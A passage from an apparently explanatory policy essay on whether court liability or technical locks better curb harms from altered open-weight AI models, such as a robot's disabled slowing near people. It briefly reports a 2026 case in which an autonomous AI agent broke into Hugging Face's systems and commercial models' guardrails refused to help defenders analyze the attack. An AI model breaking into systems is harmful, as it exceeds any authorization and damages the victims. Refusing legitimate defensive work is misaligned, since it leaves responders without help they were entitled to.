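The main objection to relying on liability is that a court acts only after someone has been hurt, and only if the victim can find the person responsible. Casper and colleagues point out that an open-weight model often passes through many people in several countries, any of whom may have introduced the harmful change. Even if the victim finds the person who did, that person may be unable to pay. A grower with $2 million in assets and insurance could cover only 1% of the damages from a $200 million disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit deters the grower too little.

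This objection is strong for the toxic-agent refusal but weak for the robot's slowing near people. A grower who disables the slowing can be identified, and has a farm and probably an insurance policy. An injured worker would know which robot was responsible, and the robot's logs may record what changed. An insurer can also act before an accident by charging more for an altered robot or refusing to cover it.

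Some of the other rules also apply before any harm occurs. The UK offense would cover possession, the Machinery Regulation requires a safety assessment before an altered machine is used again, and hosts can remove a file the day someone posts it. But these measures depend on an identifiable person or a cooperative website, and they miss a skilled modifier who keeps the model private.

Supporters of liability reply that it leaves lawful uses alone, because a court can consider what each person did, while a lock blocks security testers and thieves alike. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), the leading commercial models' guardrails blocked requests for help analyzing the attack, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

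That incident supports keeping local models available more than it supports removing refusals, since nothing in the account suggests that Hugging Face had to alter the model. It also shows that defenders can be blocked during an emergency when they depend on a model whose restrictions someone else controls. This harm is easy to overlook because it rarely makes the news, whereas an attack with an altered model would.

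The reply is weaker when the possible harm is greater, because fines and compensation can deal with some injuries from altered robots but not with a poisoning that kills thousands.
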